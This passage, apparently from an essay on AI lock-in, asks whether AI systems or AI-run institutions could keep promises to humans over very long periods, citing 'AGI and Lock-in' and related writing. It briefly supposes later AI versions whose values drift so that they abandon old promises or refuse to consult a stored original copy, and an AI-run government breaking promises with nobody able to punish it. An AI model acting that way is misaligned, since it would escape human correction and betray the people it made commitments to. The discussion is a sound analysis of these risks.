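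It is easier to preserve the wording of a promise than the willingness to keep it. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that human values seem to be a mixture of habits and intuitions. If the values of AI systems are similar, new experiences could occasionally change them. One safeguard would be to store an unaltered copy of the original system and consult it whenever a later version was inclined to abandon an old promise. This would work only if the later version was willing to consult the copy or something else made it do so.

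The evidence for such long periods is necessarily theoretical. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, a proponent of lock-in (the idea that AI could make societies stable for billions of years) called an earlier case for it "pretty hand-wavy". A post on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, had also criticised the idea. The earlier case drew on informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel, who later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*. *AGI and Lock-in* is longer and argues much more carefully that such stability is possible. That doesn't mean anyone will build an institution of this kind, or that its purpose will be to protect people, since the same methods would work just as well to preserve a plan to exploit them.

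The two proposals also conflict, because making a promise to humans enforceable may make it less likely to last. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a world government's constitution could last extremely long partly because no other states would compete with it. But if that government broke its promises to humans, nobody could punish it. Rival AI systems could punish one another, but each would then face the kind of foreign intervention that has brought down institutions in the past.

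They would also have to get the wording right. The promise about Jammeh's property covered only what lawfully belonged to him, so he could lose his house in Maryland without anyone breaking the promise. An AI institution that kept its founding text unchanged for a million years would also keep any loopholes in it.
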